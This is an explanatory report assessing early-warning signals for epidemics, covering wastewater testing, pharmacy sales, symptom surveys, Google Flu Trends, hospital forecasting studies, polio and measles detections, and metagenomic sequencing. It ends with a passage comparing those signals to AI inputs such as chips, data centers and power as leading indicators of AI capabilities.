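Irwin and colleagues conclude that sewage may give early warning of severe norovirus illness. The two-week lead over admissions is less certain than it looks, because the correlation was already 0.69 with no time shift. Admissions also averaged only about five a week across the province, so chance could easily change which shift gives the highest correlation.

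A lead of two weeks is also hard to explain from the course of the disease, since symptoms start 12 to 72 hours after infection and most patients recover within a day or two. Irwin and colleagues suggest that admissions come later because they reflect complications. The virus may also have spread among younger people before it reached older ones, since the average emergency patient was 36, while more than half of the admitted patients were 70 or older.

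Biology better explains the lack of a lead over emergency visits. Norovirus shedding peaks 2 to 5 days after infection, when most patients already feel ill. But weekly data could also hide a lead of a few days, as in Sweden's comparison of sewage with COVID-19 cases. Other illnesses also add noise. Emergency visits never fell below 595 a week, even when little norovirus was circulating, and in another study only 36.5% of children who came to emergency departments with such symptoms tested positive for it.

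Sewage testing would probably have given a health department with good data on emergency visits little or no extra warning of a norovirus wave. But it did identify the virus, which a count of people vomiting can't do.

### Pharmacy sales and symptom surveys

Some people treat themselves before they see a doctor, so medicine sales may rise before emergency visits do. Studies in Getsova and Rangelova's review found that sales of cough and fever medicines rose about 2.8 days (range 2 to 7) before the matching signal in emergency departments. Sales of diarrhoea remedies rose about two weeks before clinically confirmed outbreaks. But sales data missed more outbreaks than emergency visits did, and a Japanese study of influenza found that sales data added very little. The signal's value depends on whether people in a country usually go to a pharmacy or a doctor first.

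Surveys ask people about symptoms directly. In April 2020, the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University began a daily survey with Facebook, which invited a random sample of its American users to take it on the university's site. One question asked whether they knew anyone in their local community who was ill. Each answer covers many people, including some who never see a doctor, so the survey can detect illness with fewer participants than if it asked them only about their own health.

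A large sample doesn't make a survey representative. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found that the Delphi-Facebook survey overstated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points in May 2021, despite about 250,000 responses a week. A constant bias distorts the estimated level of illness much more than the trend, just as steady under-reporting does with case counts. If the mix of people who answer changes, the trend becomes unreliable too.

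### Do these signals improve forecasts?

A signal can run ahead of cases without adding information beyond recent case counts. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) tested whether five signals added such information in 306 American hospital regions from June to December 2020. Most of the team came from Carnegie Mellon, which ran the survey.

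They began with an autoregressive model, which predicts future cases from past cases. They then added one signal at a time and checked whether the forecasts improved. If Y is the case rate, X the added signal and a the number of days ahead, from 7 to 21, the extended model is

Y(t+a) = α + β₀Y(t) + β₁Y(t−7) + β₂Y(t−14) + γ₀X(t) + γ₁X(t−7) + γ₂X(t−14)

The model without the signal has only the first four terms on the right. The team refitted both models every day to the previous 21 days of data and estimated a middle value and a range of possible outcomes.

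Except for the Google signal, the data included only what a forecaster could have seen on each date. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes the Carnegie Mellon database that made this possible by keeping earlier versions of each series. Those versions matter because insurance records keep arriving for weeks after a visit. When the team repeated the test with the final, corrected data, the results looked up to 10% better, and the ranking of the signals changed.

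| Added signal | Age of the newest data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' visits with confirmed COVID-19, from insurance claims | 3–5 days | Among the largest gains |
| Visits for COVID-like symptoms, from a second set of claims | 3–5 days | Among the largest gains overall, but often worse than cases alone in upswings |
| Visits for COVID-like symptoms, from the first set of claims | 3–5 days | Almost no gain in forecasts, but a large gain in predicting hotspots |
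| Facebook survey | 2 days | Moderate gains, including at 21 days ahead |
| Google searches for loss of smell or taste | At least a week, but treated as zero | Moderate gains, and the only signal that helped on average in upswings |

Case counts were only one day old, so the survey had to lead them by more than a day, and the claims by two to four days, just to make up for their own delays.

McDonald and colleagues describe the gains as clear but modest. The best models beat a forecast of no change by only about 20% at short range and 10% at 21 days. But the gains disappeared when the team replaced the signals with random noise drawn from the signals' own histories, which shows that they were real.

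The gains were largest when cases were flat or falling, and mostly disappeared when cases were rising by at least 25% a week, which is when officials most need a warning. The signals also ran further ahead of cases in quiet or declining periods than in upswings. Delayed insurance records may explain part of this. The newest days of data are the least complete, so the signal can look too low when visits are rising fast.

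The exception, Google searches, was tested under unusually favorable conditions. Google began publishing the series only in September 2020, and for the rest of that year it was always at least a week late. McDonald and colleagues used it as if it had no delay, arguing that Google could have published sooner. That is a fair test of what searches could offer, but a forecaster in 2020 could not have obtained the same gain. The series was available for only about 105 of the 306 regions on average, and the team filled in the rest with zeros.

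### Early alarms from digital traces

Other researchers have asked when a rise begins, instead of how many cases will follow. In *An early warning approach to monitor COVID-19 activity with multiple digital traces*, Kogan, Clemente and colleagues (2021) examined six data sources for American states: Google searches, Twitter posts, doctors' searches in a medical reference tool, phone location data, smart thermometers and the predictions of an epidemic model. They calculated the probability that each was growing exponentially and compared the timing of that growth with the timing of growth in cases and deaths.

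In the preprint, which covered January to June 2020, the signals other than phone location began to grow about 2 to 3 weeks before confirmed cases and 3 to 4 weeks before deaths. Some of that lead may reflect a shortage of tests or public worry. Tests were scarce in March, which delayed the rise in confirmed cases, and news about the virus gave people a reason to search for symptoms before they had any. Thermometer readings are less affected by worry, although worried people may also take their temperature more often.

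Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to counties in *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*. In the 2022 preprint, they report testing the system in 97 counties, in real time and on data the models had not seen. It frequently anticipated sharp increases 1 to 6 weeks before an outbreak began, which they defined as the point when each infected person infects more than one other on average and continues to do so.

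This result looks much better than McDonald and colleagues', but the two tests measure different things. A signal can give early alarms in many counties and still barely improve forecasts, because a forecast loses accuracy every time the signal misleads it, including in quiet weeks. The county system also used outbreaks in neighbouring places, so some of its warning came from ordinary case data. An alarm that comes anywhere from 1 to 6 weeks ahead is also hard to plan around, since an epidemic that doubles every week grows twofold in 1 week and 64-fold in 6.

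Estimates of how far web searches in China run ahead of confirmed cases depend heavily on the method. *Internet-based Surveillance Systems and Infectious Diseases Prediction*, a review, describes one study of the search engine Baidu that found an average of 19.8 days between searches and confirmed cases, but the best correlation at a lag of only 0 to 4 days. A second study put the lag at 4 to 7 days, and a third, which also used the social network Weibo, put it at 3 to 16 days.

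Questions about exposure may be more informative than searches. An Italian website that advised people about COVID-19 asked whether they had been in contact with a case. According to *Digital Surveillance Through an Online Decision Support Tool for COVID-19*, reports of contact ran a week ahead of trends in the national surveillance system. That lead is plausible because contact comes before illness, and reporting adds delay. The researchers warn that search volumes depend strongly on media coverage, which may not reflect the epidemic.

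### Google Flu Trends

The best-known search-based system, Google Flu Trends, failed years before COVID-19. It estimated how much influenza was circulating in the United States from Google searches. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) described the method.

The official measure was the percentage of visits to a network of doctors that were for influenza-like illness. The CDC published it with a lag of one to two weeks. Google could count searches within about a day, so it aimed to estimate the current percentage before the CDC published it. The promised lead was over the publication date, not over patients' visits to the doctor.

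The team took the 50 million most common American search queries from 2003 to 2008 and tested each one separately against the official data with the equation

logit(I) = β₀ + β₁·logit(Q) + error

Here, I is the share of doctors' visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that used the query, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1−p)), which makes it possible to fit a straight line to shares between 0 and 1. They ranked the queries by fit across nine regions, added together the searches for the top-ranked ones and found that 45 queries gave the best result. Over 42 later weeks not used to build the model, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

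The selection method could pick queries that matched flu trends only by coincidence. In the paper, queries about high school basketball ranked in the top 100 because the season coincides with flu season, and the model's performance dropped sharply when the team added the 81st query, "oscar nominations". The team kept such queries out of the final model, but other queries might have matched the winters of those years for equally irrelevant reasons.

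The first real test of Google Flu Trends came in the spring of 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus caused a pandemic outside the usual season. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) found in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that the original model completely missed the first wave. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States during the 2009 Influenza Virus A (H1N1) Pandemic*, by Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) at Google and the CDC, reported a correlation of only 0.29 between the model and the official data that summer.

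The choice of queries was part of the cause. Eleven of the original 45 concerned complications of flu, and only four were names for flu itself. Cook and colleagues found that people searched differently during the pandemic, particularly for those two categories. Google released a new model in September 2009 with more queries directly about flu, and its correlation for the same summer was 0.95. But Google had built the new model with data from the start of the pandemic, so this figure is weak evidence of how well it would have done at the time.

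The new model then erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014, *The Parable of Google Flu*). In early 2013, they were more than double the official figure. News coverage of a severe flu season may have led healthy people to search that winter, but it can't explain two years of overestimates.

Lazer and colleagues also compared Google Flu Trends with a projection from the CDC's older data. From 2011 to 2013, the average error was 0.49 percentage points for Google's estimates, 0.31 for the projection and 0.23 for a combination of the two. So the search data contained useful information, but Google's estimates alone were less accurate than the simple projection, which used no search data.

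One of the two main problems Lazer and colleagues found in Google Flu Trends was overfitting, which means matching accidental patterns in the data used to build a model. Google's team had chosen from 50 million search queries to fit 1,152 data points, which covered only a few winters. With that many candidates, some queries will follow the flu curve closely by chance or because they also peak in winter. Lazer and colleagues described the original model as part flu detector and part winter detector, which is consistent with its failure in the spring of 2009.

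The other problem was that the search engine kept changing. In June 2011, Google said it had begun to suggest additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 it said that searches for symptoms such as fever and cough now returned possible diagnoses. Both changes could increase flu searches without any change in flu. Google made them to improve its search service, but the flu model assumed the search engine stayed the same. Lazer and colleagues could not show how much each change contributed, because Google did not publish the data needed to reproduce the model.

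Google began to use CDC data in its model in 2014 and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

### What later models corrected

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) proposed a replacement for Google's model in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. Their model combines searches with the past year's CDC figures, which Google had ignored. It is refitted every week on the most recent two years of data, so a query can lose influence when people start using it differently. A penalty on the size of the coefficients removes queries that add little, which reduces overfitting. The researchers tested the model using only the information available at the time of each weekly estimate, and reported smaller errors than those of Google's last model.

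McDonald and colleagues' COVID-19 models follow the same principles, with a shorter window of 21 days. These systems are more reliable than Google Flu Trends, but they need recent official counts to correct their estimates, so they can't replace slow official data, which was the main attraction of Google Flu Trends.

Refitting also can't prevent the relationship between a signal and infections from changing. Searches for loss of smell were a good signal in 2020 because many people with COVID-19 lost their sense of smell and few people with other illnesses did. In *Symptom prevalence, duration, and risk of hospital admission*, Menni, Valdes and colleagues (2022) found that 53% of infected people in Britain reported the symptom when the Delta variant dominated, but only 17% when Omicron did. The same number of infections would have produced roughly a third as many of these searches under Omicron,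 so a model fitted during Delta would have underestimated infections. The platforms also changed, with the Facebook survey ending in June 2022 and Twitter ending free access to its data in 2023.

Changes in shedding usually distort sewage data slowly, but search behaviour can change overnight. If a news story doubles the number of searches per infection, a flat epidemic will look as if it has doubled. Refitting the model every week will eventually correct for the new ratio, but only after the official counts for that period arrive. Until then, the model can't distinguish more infections from more searches per infection, so search data are unreliable in the weeks when they were supposed to provide early warning.

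## What have early signals been used for, and did they help?

Health agencies have used early signals mainly to forecast hospital admissions and look for undiagnosed infections, and have begun using them to look for pathogens that nobody has described yet. Most of the evidence concerns sewage, because laboratories can keep testing it when people stop taking tests or change what they search for online.

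### Forecasting hospital admissions

*Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations* (Hill, Alazawi and colleagues, 2023) tested how much adding sewage data reduced the error in forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in New York State. The sewage data came from 109 treatment plants serving 13.8 million people. The model predicts new admissions per 100,000 people ten days ahead, the lag at which sewage readings and admissions correlated best. Without sewage data, it uses current admissions, the share of COVID-19 tests that were positive, vaccination, age, long-term illness and holidays.

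On data from April 2020 to March 2022, adding sewage data to the forecasts cut their error by 11% for the whole state, 15% for regions, 11% for counties and 5% for areas served by a single treatment plant. Error here is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the forecast's average absolute error divided by that of a benchmark, usually a forecast that repeats the latest known value.

The gain was smaller when the researchers fitted the county model to data from spring 2022 only.

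| County model, spring 2022 | Error (MASE) |
|---|---|
| Current admissions, vaccination, age, illness and holidays | 0.75 |
| The same plus sewage | 0.67 |
| The same plus test positivity | 0.57 |
| The same plus both | 0.53 |

Sewage improved on test positivity by 7%. But a health department that could use only one of them would have done better with test positivity, although the paper's full title calls sewage forecasts "superior to cases and test positivity". The abstract also reports that predictions differed from observed admissions by only 0.013 per 100,000 on average. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average, so it shows that the model wasn't biased but doesn't show that individual forecasts were close.

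A health department would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Most plants took one sample a week, and the researchers filled in the days between by drawing a straight line from one sample to the next. Many of the test forecasts therefore used a sample that had not yet been taken on the day of the forecast. The researchers also tested the model on a random fifth of the records. Each record is a seven-day average that shares six of its days with the record for the day before or after, and those neighbouring records may have been in the training data.

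A stricter test used data from June 2022 and five counties that the researchers had left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and observed admissions was 0.56, compared with 0.77 in the random test. An earlier version, fitted to data up to March 2022, had a correlation of only 0.33 over the following months. Forecasters have to keep refitting the model, as with the search-based flu models.

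The direction of the trend in sewage virus levels was a poor guide to hospital admissions on its own. Hill and colleagues compared two-week trends in sewage with two-week trends in admissions ten days later. Only 56% of the rises in admissions matched a rise in sewage levels. When they counted only changes of more than 10%, 58% of the rises in sewage levels matched a rise in admissions.

Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *EpiFlow*, asked the same question in Virginia, with weekly data from October 2021 to December 2023. Their model predicts this week's admissions h from the previous two weeks of admissions and of a sewage index v:

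h(t) = c + a₁h(t−1) + a₂h(t−2) + b₁v(t−1) + b₂v(t−2) + error

A matching equation predicts the sewage index, so the model can forecast one week at a time. The researchers smoothed the index and refitted the model every week. They used only a short stretch of recent data because they found that longer histories made the noisy index harder to predict.

They compared this model with ARIMA, a standard method that forecasts admissions from past admissions alone, and with a version that also uses sewage data. Each model gave a range that should contain the true number of admissions 95% of the time. The table shows how often each range did for forecasts four weeks ahead.

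| Phase of the epidemic | ARIMA, no sewage | ARIMA with sewage | Two-equation model with sewage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge (167 forecasts) | 43% | 44% | 66% |
| Plateau (28 forecasts) | 64% | 32% | 82% |
| Decline (225 forecasts) | 56% | 43% | 73% |

All three models were overconfident, since none came near 95% coverage. The two-equation model was clearly the best in surges. It also had the best weighted interval score, which penalises wide ranges as well as misses, so its advantage didn't come just from giving wider ranges. During plateaus, plain ARIMA was competitive.

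How much the sewage data contributed is less clear, because the winning model differs from plain ARIMA in both structure and data. Adding sewage data to ARIMA gave no gain in surges and made the ranges less reliable at other times. A fairer comparison would run the two-equation model with b₁ and b₂ set to zero. In surges, sewage mostly led admissions by one to two weeks, so a two-week reporting delay should cancel that lead. When Adiga and colleagues simulated that delay, their model did worse but still beat ARIMA, which suggests that part of its advantage doesn't come from early warning.

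The Virginia result differs from McDonald and colleagues' finding that extra signals helped least when cases were rising, possibly because the two studies forecast different things. McDonald and colleagues predicted cases from day-old case counts, while Adiga and colleagues predicted hospital admissions, which come later than cases and so leave more room for an earlier signal to help.

Hospital forecasts several weeks ahead also need a forecast of the sewage signal. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (Alhassan, Karami and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models for this. Every week from March 2022 to September 2024, the models predicted the CDC's national and regional sewage index one to four weeks ahead, using only the index's previous ten weeks. One of the best models for the coming week had an average error of 0.47 index points nationally, and the lowest error at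 three weeks was 0.74. The study didn't predict admissions, so it can't show whether sewage data improves hospital forecasts. But it helps explain why sewage data adds less at long range, since errors in the predicted sewage levels make any forecast that depends on them less accurate.

Hill and colleagues expect that ten days' notice would help hospitals move staff and supplies. Neither they nor Adiga and colleagues studied whether any hospital used such a forecast.

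### Infections that no doctor has reported

Polio is the clearest case for testing sewage. The virus paralyses fewer than one in 100 of the people it infects, so hundreds may carry it before a doctor sees a paralysed patient. Sewage testing can therefore detect polio weeks or months before the first diagnosis, a much longer lead than it gives for COVID-19 cases.

In London, laboratories found related polioviruses in sewage samples from February 2022 onwards. The viruses descended from the weakened live virus in the oral vaccine, which can regain the ability to paralyse as it spreads among unvaccinated people. Single vaccine viruses turn up in British sewage in most years, probably from travellers, so officials waited for related viruses in successive samples before UKHSA declared a national incident in June. In August, the health service began offering an extra vaccine dose to all children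 in London aged one to nine. Doctors found no one in Britain who had been paralysed by the virus. Nobody can tell whether the extra doses prevented any paralysis, because the outbreak might have died out in a mostly vaccinated city anyway.

Poliovirus reappeared in English sewage in November 2024, this time outside London as well. According to Nation.Cymru's *New monitoring programme to track polio and other viruses across Wales*, the viruses are genetically linked to one that is circulating in several African countries and has also been found in sewage in Spain, Poland and Germany. Wales has not detected poliovirus and is setting up regular monitoring at 11 sites.

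Israel's experience was similar to London's. Its laboratories found wild poliovirus in sewage when the country had no polio patients, and health authorities responded with further vaccination, according to *Wastewater Surveillance Can Function as an Early Warning System for COVID-19* (Assoum, Lau and colleagues, 2023).

An early signal of polio in New York State sewage went unnoticed because nobody had tested the sample for the virus. In July 2022, health officials announced that polio had paralysed a young man in Rockland County, north of New York City. Laboratories then tested sewage kept from COVID-19 monitoring and found poliovirus in a sample taken more than three weeks before he fell ill.

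The same thing happened with H5 influenza, a bird flu that spread through American dairy cattle in 2024. Sewage collected in Texas in early March contained its genetic material, but laboratories reported this only after the US Department of Agriculture announced the virus in cattle on 25 March, so the signal gave no warning. Texas reported an infected dairy worker on 1 April. H5 in sewage is also hard to interpret, because it can come from milk and other farm waste rather than from infected people.

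Wastewater can give useful advance warning of measles. Sewage collected in Houston on 7 January 2025 contained measles genetic material, and ten days later the city confirmed two cases in the area served by the same treatment plant. Sequencing the sample takes up some of those ten days. Sewage also can't identify patients, so it doesn't allow officials to trace their contacts, which is the usual response to measles. But a detection can still alert doctors to look out for the rash and help officials decide where to offer vaccines.

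The dates are best documented for outbreaks in places that had almost no COVID-19. Assoum and colleagues describe two outbreaks in Queensland, Australia, which kept the virus out for most of 2020 and 2021 with border closures and short lockdowns. *Coupling freedom from disease principles and early warning from wastewater surveillance* (Larsen, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes three outbreaks in college towns in upstate New York as students returned.

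| Place | Sewage signal | Cases | Lead of sewage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairns, Queensland | 24 February 2021 | First case on 28 February | 4 days |
| Inner west Brisbane, Queensland | 22 July 2021 | First case on 29 July | 7 days |
| Cortland, New York | First trace on 1 September 2020, measurable amount on 8 September | Sharp rise from 10 September | 9 or 2 days |
| Oswego, New York | Measurable amount on 2 September 2020 | Sharp rise from 10 September | 8 days |
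| Oneonta, New York | Measurable amount on 1 September 2020 | Sharp rise from 31 August | −1 day |

Larsen and colleagues conclude that sewage gave about a week's warning of all three New York outbreaks. The dates in their text support this for Oswego but not for Oneonta, where cases started rising a day before the laboratory found a measurable amount of virus. The answer for Cortland depends on whether a trace too faint to measure counts as a warning. All the dates in the table are sampling dates, so laboratory work and reporting would shorten the warning times further.

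The Brisbane signal came from a sampler in a catchment of no more than 100,000 people. The city's largest treatment plant, which is further down the same sewer network and serves more than 800,000 people, did not detect the outbreak, because so much other sewage diluted the virus. Nobody in the smaller catchment had tested positive in the previous nine days, so the result stood out. The outbreak grew to 98 cases, and south-east Queensland went into lockdown on 31 July, two days after the first case.

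In Cairns, the link between the signal and the outbreak is weaker. The positive sample came from the plant serving the south of the city, but the first two patients lived in areas served by the other two plants. After the positive result, nobody took another sample until 2 March, by which time both patients had tested positive.

Assoum and colleagues reported a positive predictive value of 71% for samples in Brisbane and 50% in Cairns. These figures are a poor measure of early warning, because a positive sample counted as correct if anyone in the area tested positive within five days before or after it. Brisbane's signal of 22 July therefore counted as a false alarm because it came seven days before the first case, while positive samples taken mid-outbreak, when the outbreak was already known, counted as successes.

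Assoum and colleagues report no public health action in response to either signal. They think an early warning might have led to more testing and perhaps avoided a costly lockdown, but they accept that nobody can know whether it would have contained the outbreaks. Health officials in Queensland disagreed about whether sewage testing was useful and were unwilling to put more money into it. Many plants sampled only once or twice a week, and the water companies weren't paid for the work. The programme's dashboard didn't show sewage and case data together until November 2021, shortly before Omicron made the debate over sewage testing irrelevant.

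### Can a negative result show that a town is safe?

A negative sample might also be useful if it let officials keep schools and shops open. Larsen and colleagues examined 468 samples with no detectable virus, using case data from the week of each sample. They found that 35% came from places with no reported cases, and 92% from places where the CDC would have rated the risk of transmission as moderate or lower. A single negative is therefore decent evidence that the virus isn't widespread, but it doesn't show that the virus is absent.

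Repeated negatives should be more convincing. If one negative result gives a probability s that the town is free of the virus, Larsen and colleagues calculate the probability after n negatives in a row as

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

They set s at 0.35 for places with fewer than 100,000 people and at 0.07 for the largest place, which had 500,000. Five negatives in a row would then give a probability of 88% in a small town and 30% in the large city.

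The formula assumes that each sample is an independent chance to find the virus. If the laboratory misses it one week because too few people are infected, it will probably miss it the next week for the same reason, so the 88% is too high. The 0.35 also depends on how common COVID-19 was in upstate New York in 2020. In a region with more infections, fewer of the negatives would come from towns with none. The same reasoning is safer for polio, because laboratories can keep sampling for years and a long run of negatives covers many chances to detect the virus.

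### Finding a pathogen nobody is looking for

PCR finds only the stretch of genetic material that a laboratory has chosen in advance, which is why stored samples in New York and Texas could contain a warning that nobody saw. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample. Laboratories extract this material, turn the RNA into DNA, and use a machine to read the order of the chemical letters in hundreds of millions of short fragments. Most of these reads come from bacteria. Software compares the rest with databases of known viruses, which is enough to find a known pathogen or a close relative.

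A pathogen unlike anything in the databases needs another approach. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially, and the pathogen's share of the reads should grow at the same rate. Software can therefore cut every read into short strings of about 40 letters, count how often each string appears in each week's sample, and pick out the strings whose counts keep multiplying by a similar factor. If many of these strings overlap, analysts can join them into a longer piece of a genome. If the same strings grew in several cities, an accident at one plant would be a less likely explanation. A laboratory could then design a PCR test for the new sequence and use it on patients.

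The number of infections that must occur before the software notices depends on how much the laboratory sequences. Let N be the number of reads per week, p the share of people newly infected that week, and q the share of reads that come from the pathogen for each unit of p. The pathogen then produces N·q·p reads in a week. If detection takes R reads in total, it happens when the share of people infected so far reaches

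R / (N·q)

The share of people infected before a virus is detected depends heavily on the detection method. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory makes a billion reads a week, and one read in 10 million comes from the virus when 1% of people catch it in a week. Then N·q is 10,000. If the virus resembles a known one, software may recognise it from about 20 reads, which the laboratory would have once 0.2% of people had caught it.

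Looking for growth alone requires many more reads. If the genome has 30,000 letters and each read covers 150, any one letter turns up about once in every 200 reads. Seeing a particular string ten times, roughly the minimum for a convincing upward curve, would take at least 2,000 reads. By then, 20% of people would have caught the virus, which is much too late. Sequencing 100 times as much would bring the figure back to 0.2%, but would cost much more. Doubling the number of reads gives only one more doubling time of warning.

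Strings from harmless sources, such as a plant virus in a popular seasonal food, bacteria that multiply in warm sewers or a new batch of laboratory chemicals, can also increase for several weeks. An analyst who sets the threshold low enough to catch a new virus early will have to investigate these too.

England is building a programme that could test some of this. In September 2026, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) announced PRISM (Pathogen Risk Intelligence through Surveillance and Modelling), which expands development work that began in April 2025. It reuses samples and sites from polio monitoring and covers the sewage of about 25 million people. UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) describes the main idea as testing one sample for many pathogens at once, whereas earlier government programmes tended to look for one at a time.

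PRISM currently tests for norovirus, influenza A and B, RSV, SARS-CoV-2 and a few other common viruses. New targets for the coming year include measles, mpox, avian influenza, Lassa fever and MERS, a severe respiratory disease caused by another coronavirus. UKHSA says it chose them to prepare for possible threats, not because they are widespread in Britain. It also plans to sample at hospitals and transport hubs and to explore testing the air.

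PRISM also uses an untargeted method that can detect organisms nobody has specified in advance. But the current approach records only whether a pathogen is present, and detecting exponential growth requires measuring amounts that can be compared from week to week. UKHSA's two accounts of the programme give no estimate of how many people would be infected before it detected a new pathogen. The agency intends to check the method's accuracy against other technologies before using the data more widely, so PRISM is best seen as still in development.

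### When is a warning early enough?

A warning can prevent an event, such as spread from a first case or a shortage of hospital beds, only if the usable lead is longer than the response time. Response time is the number of days from a credible warning until a countermeasure starts to work, including the time to decide, organise and wait for the effect.

The school in upstate New York did not meet this condition. Its sewage readings best matched cases one day later. The automatic sampler ran until evening, and the sample then travelled overnight to a laboratory in Syracuse. *Precision public health in schools enabled by wastewater surveillance* points out that even with same-day analysis, the result would reach the school on the day someone could report a positive test. An infected pupil could have passed on the virus before then, so closing classrooms or testing everyone after a positive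 sample could not have prevented all transmission.

The timing of the school's worst surge made early warning from sewage harder still. Staff recorded 27 cases on 3 and 4 January 2022, the first two days after the holiday, partly because they entered diagnoses made during the holiday on the next school day. They took sewage samples only on Wednesdays and Thursdays, so the first sample of the new term came after the surge. Pupils who caught the virus at home over the break had not been using the school's toilets.

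Over the year, 27 of the school's 28 samples contained traces of the virus, so a positive result alone carried almost no information. *Precision public health in schools enabled by wastewater surveillance* suggests that sewage testing is more useful for confirming that transmission is low or that face masks are working, which could help a school avoid closing unnecessarily. Officials can use a signal this way even if it gives no earlier warning than case counts.

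Hospital forecasts are more likely to meet the condition. In New York, 80% of samples had results within two days and 90% within three, which leaves seven or eight of the ten days. That is probably enough time to postpone some operations or change staff rotas, unless the hospital waits for a second weekly sample.

Polio meets the condition easily, because the aim is to prevent paralysis, which most infections never cause. London's health service began extra vaccinations about seven weeks after the declaration of a national incident. An epidemic that doubles every three days would grow about 80,000-fold in that time, so a response that slow would be useless against it.

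Having enough time to respond doesn't guarantee a response. Brisbane had up to seven days, less laboratory time, and the obvious step was to ask people in one small area to take a test, but there is no record of any response in that time.

The condition is also stricter than necessary for an epidemic that is already growing, because acting a few days earlier still makes the epidemic smaller, even if that is too late for the first patients.

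### Cost, and the missing evidence on health

Sewage testing is cheap per person in large populations. Hill and colleagues give a price of $225 per sample in New York, including shipping. Testing all 109 plants once a week would cost about $1.3 million a year, or 9 cents per person covered, not counting the time of plant staff and analysts. The school's 28 samples would cost $6,300 at the same price, or almost $9 for each of its roughly 700 pupils and staff. Testing small catchments gives earlier and more specific signals, as in Brisbane, but can cost about a hundred times as much per person.

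Many programmes depend on temporary money. PRISM's expansion has £3 million over two years from a government security fund, or about 6 pence a year for each person it now covers. UKHSA hopes PRISM will eventually become a permanent part of the agency's work. Duke-NUS, a medical school in Singapore, is leading a three-year project with a €2 million grant from the European Union to help Asian countries build sewage surveillance, starting with diseases that vaccines can prevent (Duke-NUS 2026). Short grants are poorly suited to systems meant to catch rare events, since a new pathogen may arrive after the money has run out.

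Whether even a low-priced programme is worth having depends on how many infections, hospital stays or unnecessary closures it prevents, and none of the studies and programmes described above measured this. Larsen and colleagues argue that a statewide sewage network in early 2020 would probably have allowed more precise restrictions, and perhaps shorter ones. This is a reasonable guess, but their data can't test it because no official in their study used the signal to make a decision.

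A state could test directly whether sewage data help by monitoring many similar towns, choosing half of them at random, and giving only those health departments the results as they arrive. If sewage data help, the towns that receive them should act earlier and have fewer hospital admissions. The differences might be small, and the state would need many towns and several waves to detect them. Withholding results could be hard to defend in an emergency, but less so in an ordinary winter.

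Some health departments are instead trying to respond faster. Parsch and Anderson (2026), in *Using Wastewater Surveillance, Partnerships, and Predictive Modeling to Support Public Health Response*, describe the programme in Louisville, Kentucky, where researchers combined sewage readings with weather data to predict school attendance in the 2025–26 school year. They say that the sewage data have helped officials judge whether a rise in cases reflects wider spread, but they don't report that the data changed any decision or improved anyone's health. About six years after researchers began testing its sewage, the city is still developing rules for how to respond to particular findings. Agreeing on those rules before an outbreak would save time that officials would otherwise spend debating what a signal means.

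## Which AI inputs move before AI capabilities do, and by how long?

If growth in AI capabilities corresponds to the spread of infections, then published benchmark results (scores on standard tests) and model releases correspond to confirmed cases, because a capability appears in them only if a developer chooses to test or sell it. Chip purchases, data centers and other AI inputs correspond to sewage readings and emergency visits.

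The comparison fails at that last step because sewage carries traces of infections that already exist, while AI inputs help cause capabilities that don't exist yet. Inputs can therefore move years before capabilities do, but a company may build a data center and never train a better model in it. The closest epidemic signal is the Italian website's question about contact with a case, since contact comes before infection and doesn't always lead to it.

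Better AI capabilities can also drive growth in inputs. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) describe better and cheaper technology as persuading firms to invest. The boom in AI chips fits that order. According to *Trends in AI*, by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A jump in inputs may therefore be a delayed response to the last generation of models as well as an early signal of the next.

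We can better measure how far ahead AI inputs move by adding up how long each step from input to capability takes, as Bibby and colleagues did for wastewater surveillance. Cross-correlation can't measure this lead because inputs and capabilities have both grown fairly steadily, which hides it.

### From power to chips

The more computing power a company wants, the longer it takes to get. Epoch AI estimates that renting chips for up to about $30 million takes almost no time, while buying $30 million to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A new data center takes one to two years, and a very large one, or the power plant to run it, takes two to three. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. These are rounded guesses from a handful of examples, and there are exceptions, such as Colossus, which xAI built with more than 100,000 chips in 122 days.

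The largest projects therefore give the longest notice, and a developer who rents a thousand chips for two months gives almost none.

Electricity is often the first input to move at a new data center site. Grid operators sometimes publish requests from large new users. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, did so in 2024. But some developers now build their own power plants. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the companies building data centers for OpenAI are adding 6.8 gigawatts of their own generation, more than the peak demand of any American city except New York. Gas turbines need an air-quality permit, so this part of the signal appears at the local permit office instead of the grid operator.

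Permits and cleared land come next, followed by construction. The US Census Bureau publishes monthly spending on data center construction, which Soto and colleagues call a leading indicator of demand for computing because the buildings are finished before the computers are installed. However, this spending is the smaller part of a data center's cost. At the rates in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $38 billion, of which the building, land and utilities account for $12 billion.

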